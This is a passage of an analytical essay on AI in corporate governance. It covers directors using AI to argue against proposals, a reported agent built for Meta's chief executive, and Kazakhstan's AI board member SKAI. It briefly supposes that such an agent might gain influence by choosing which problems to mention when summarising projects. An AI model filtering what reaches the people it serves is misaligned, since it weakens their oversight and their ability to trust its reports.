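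Some directors use AI to create disagreement. Brian Stafford, who runs the board software company Diligent, told Birchall about a chief executive who has AI play an activist investor, and about a director at another company who asks AI to argue against every acquisition. This could strengthen human authority, because the directors hear objections that nobody wants to raise in front of colleagues. Another chief executive told Stafford he would immediately replace a couple of his directors with AI, and asked if it could cost half as much as they did. "I want to make them nervous," he said. He may have been half joking, but directors who fear for their seats will probably challenge him less, so AI could weaken a board even before anyone installs it.

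The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was building an AI agent to help him do his job, for instance by finding answers he would otherwise have to get through several layers of staff. The agent has no post at Meta. Zuckerberg decides what to ask it and what to do with the answers. He also controls most of the shareholders' votes, so the board can't realistically dismiss him.

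An agent like this could increase a chief executive's real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded boss approves what she can't check, and Zuckerberg could use the agent to check what his managers tell him. The managers would lose some of their influence because they could no longer choose what reaches him. But some of that influence might pass to the agent, which would decide which problems to mention when it summarises a project, just as a manager does.

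### Titles and power

There are too few of these appointments to estimate how well AI performs in a senior post, and most of the companies stood to gain from the attention. When SKAI joined the board, Fergana News, a Central Asian outlet, asked whether the move would help to reform the fund or was "simply a publicity stunt". Anthropic's account is the most credible, because a company that sells AI had little to gain by inventing failures by its own product, such as giving away tungsten.

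The cases also give a skewed picture of where AI has power. A company gets favourable headlines for appointing an AI director, but it has good reasons to keep quiet if its human directors approve whatever an AI recommends. Shareholders might ask what they are paying the directors for, and a court might ask whether the directors had done their duty. Outsiders will therefore hear about most AIs with a title, including those with little influence, but about few of the influential AIs without one.

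The 2021 theory expected AI to remain an adviser until it could fully simulate human mental states, but even a few cases can disprove a general claim like this. Kazakhstan's government gave an AI, SKAI, a vote on the board of its largest state holding company before AI had reached that point, and despite a law that seems to forbid it. Owners can evidently give an AI formal authority before it is capable of using it well. The government can still remove SKAI whenever it likes, so humans kept final authority.

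Disclosure could make later cases more useful. Samruk-Kazyna could publish how SKAI and the human directors voted on each matter since SKAI joined the board. If SKAI always voted with the majority, its vote would have made no difference, but its advice might still have greatly influenced the directors. Only a record of their views from before they saw SKAI's analysis would show whether it did.
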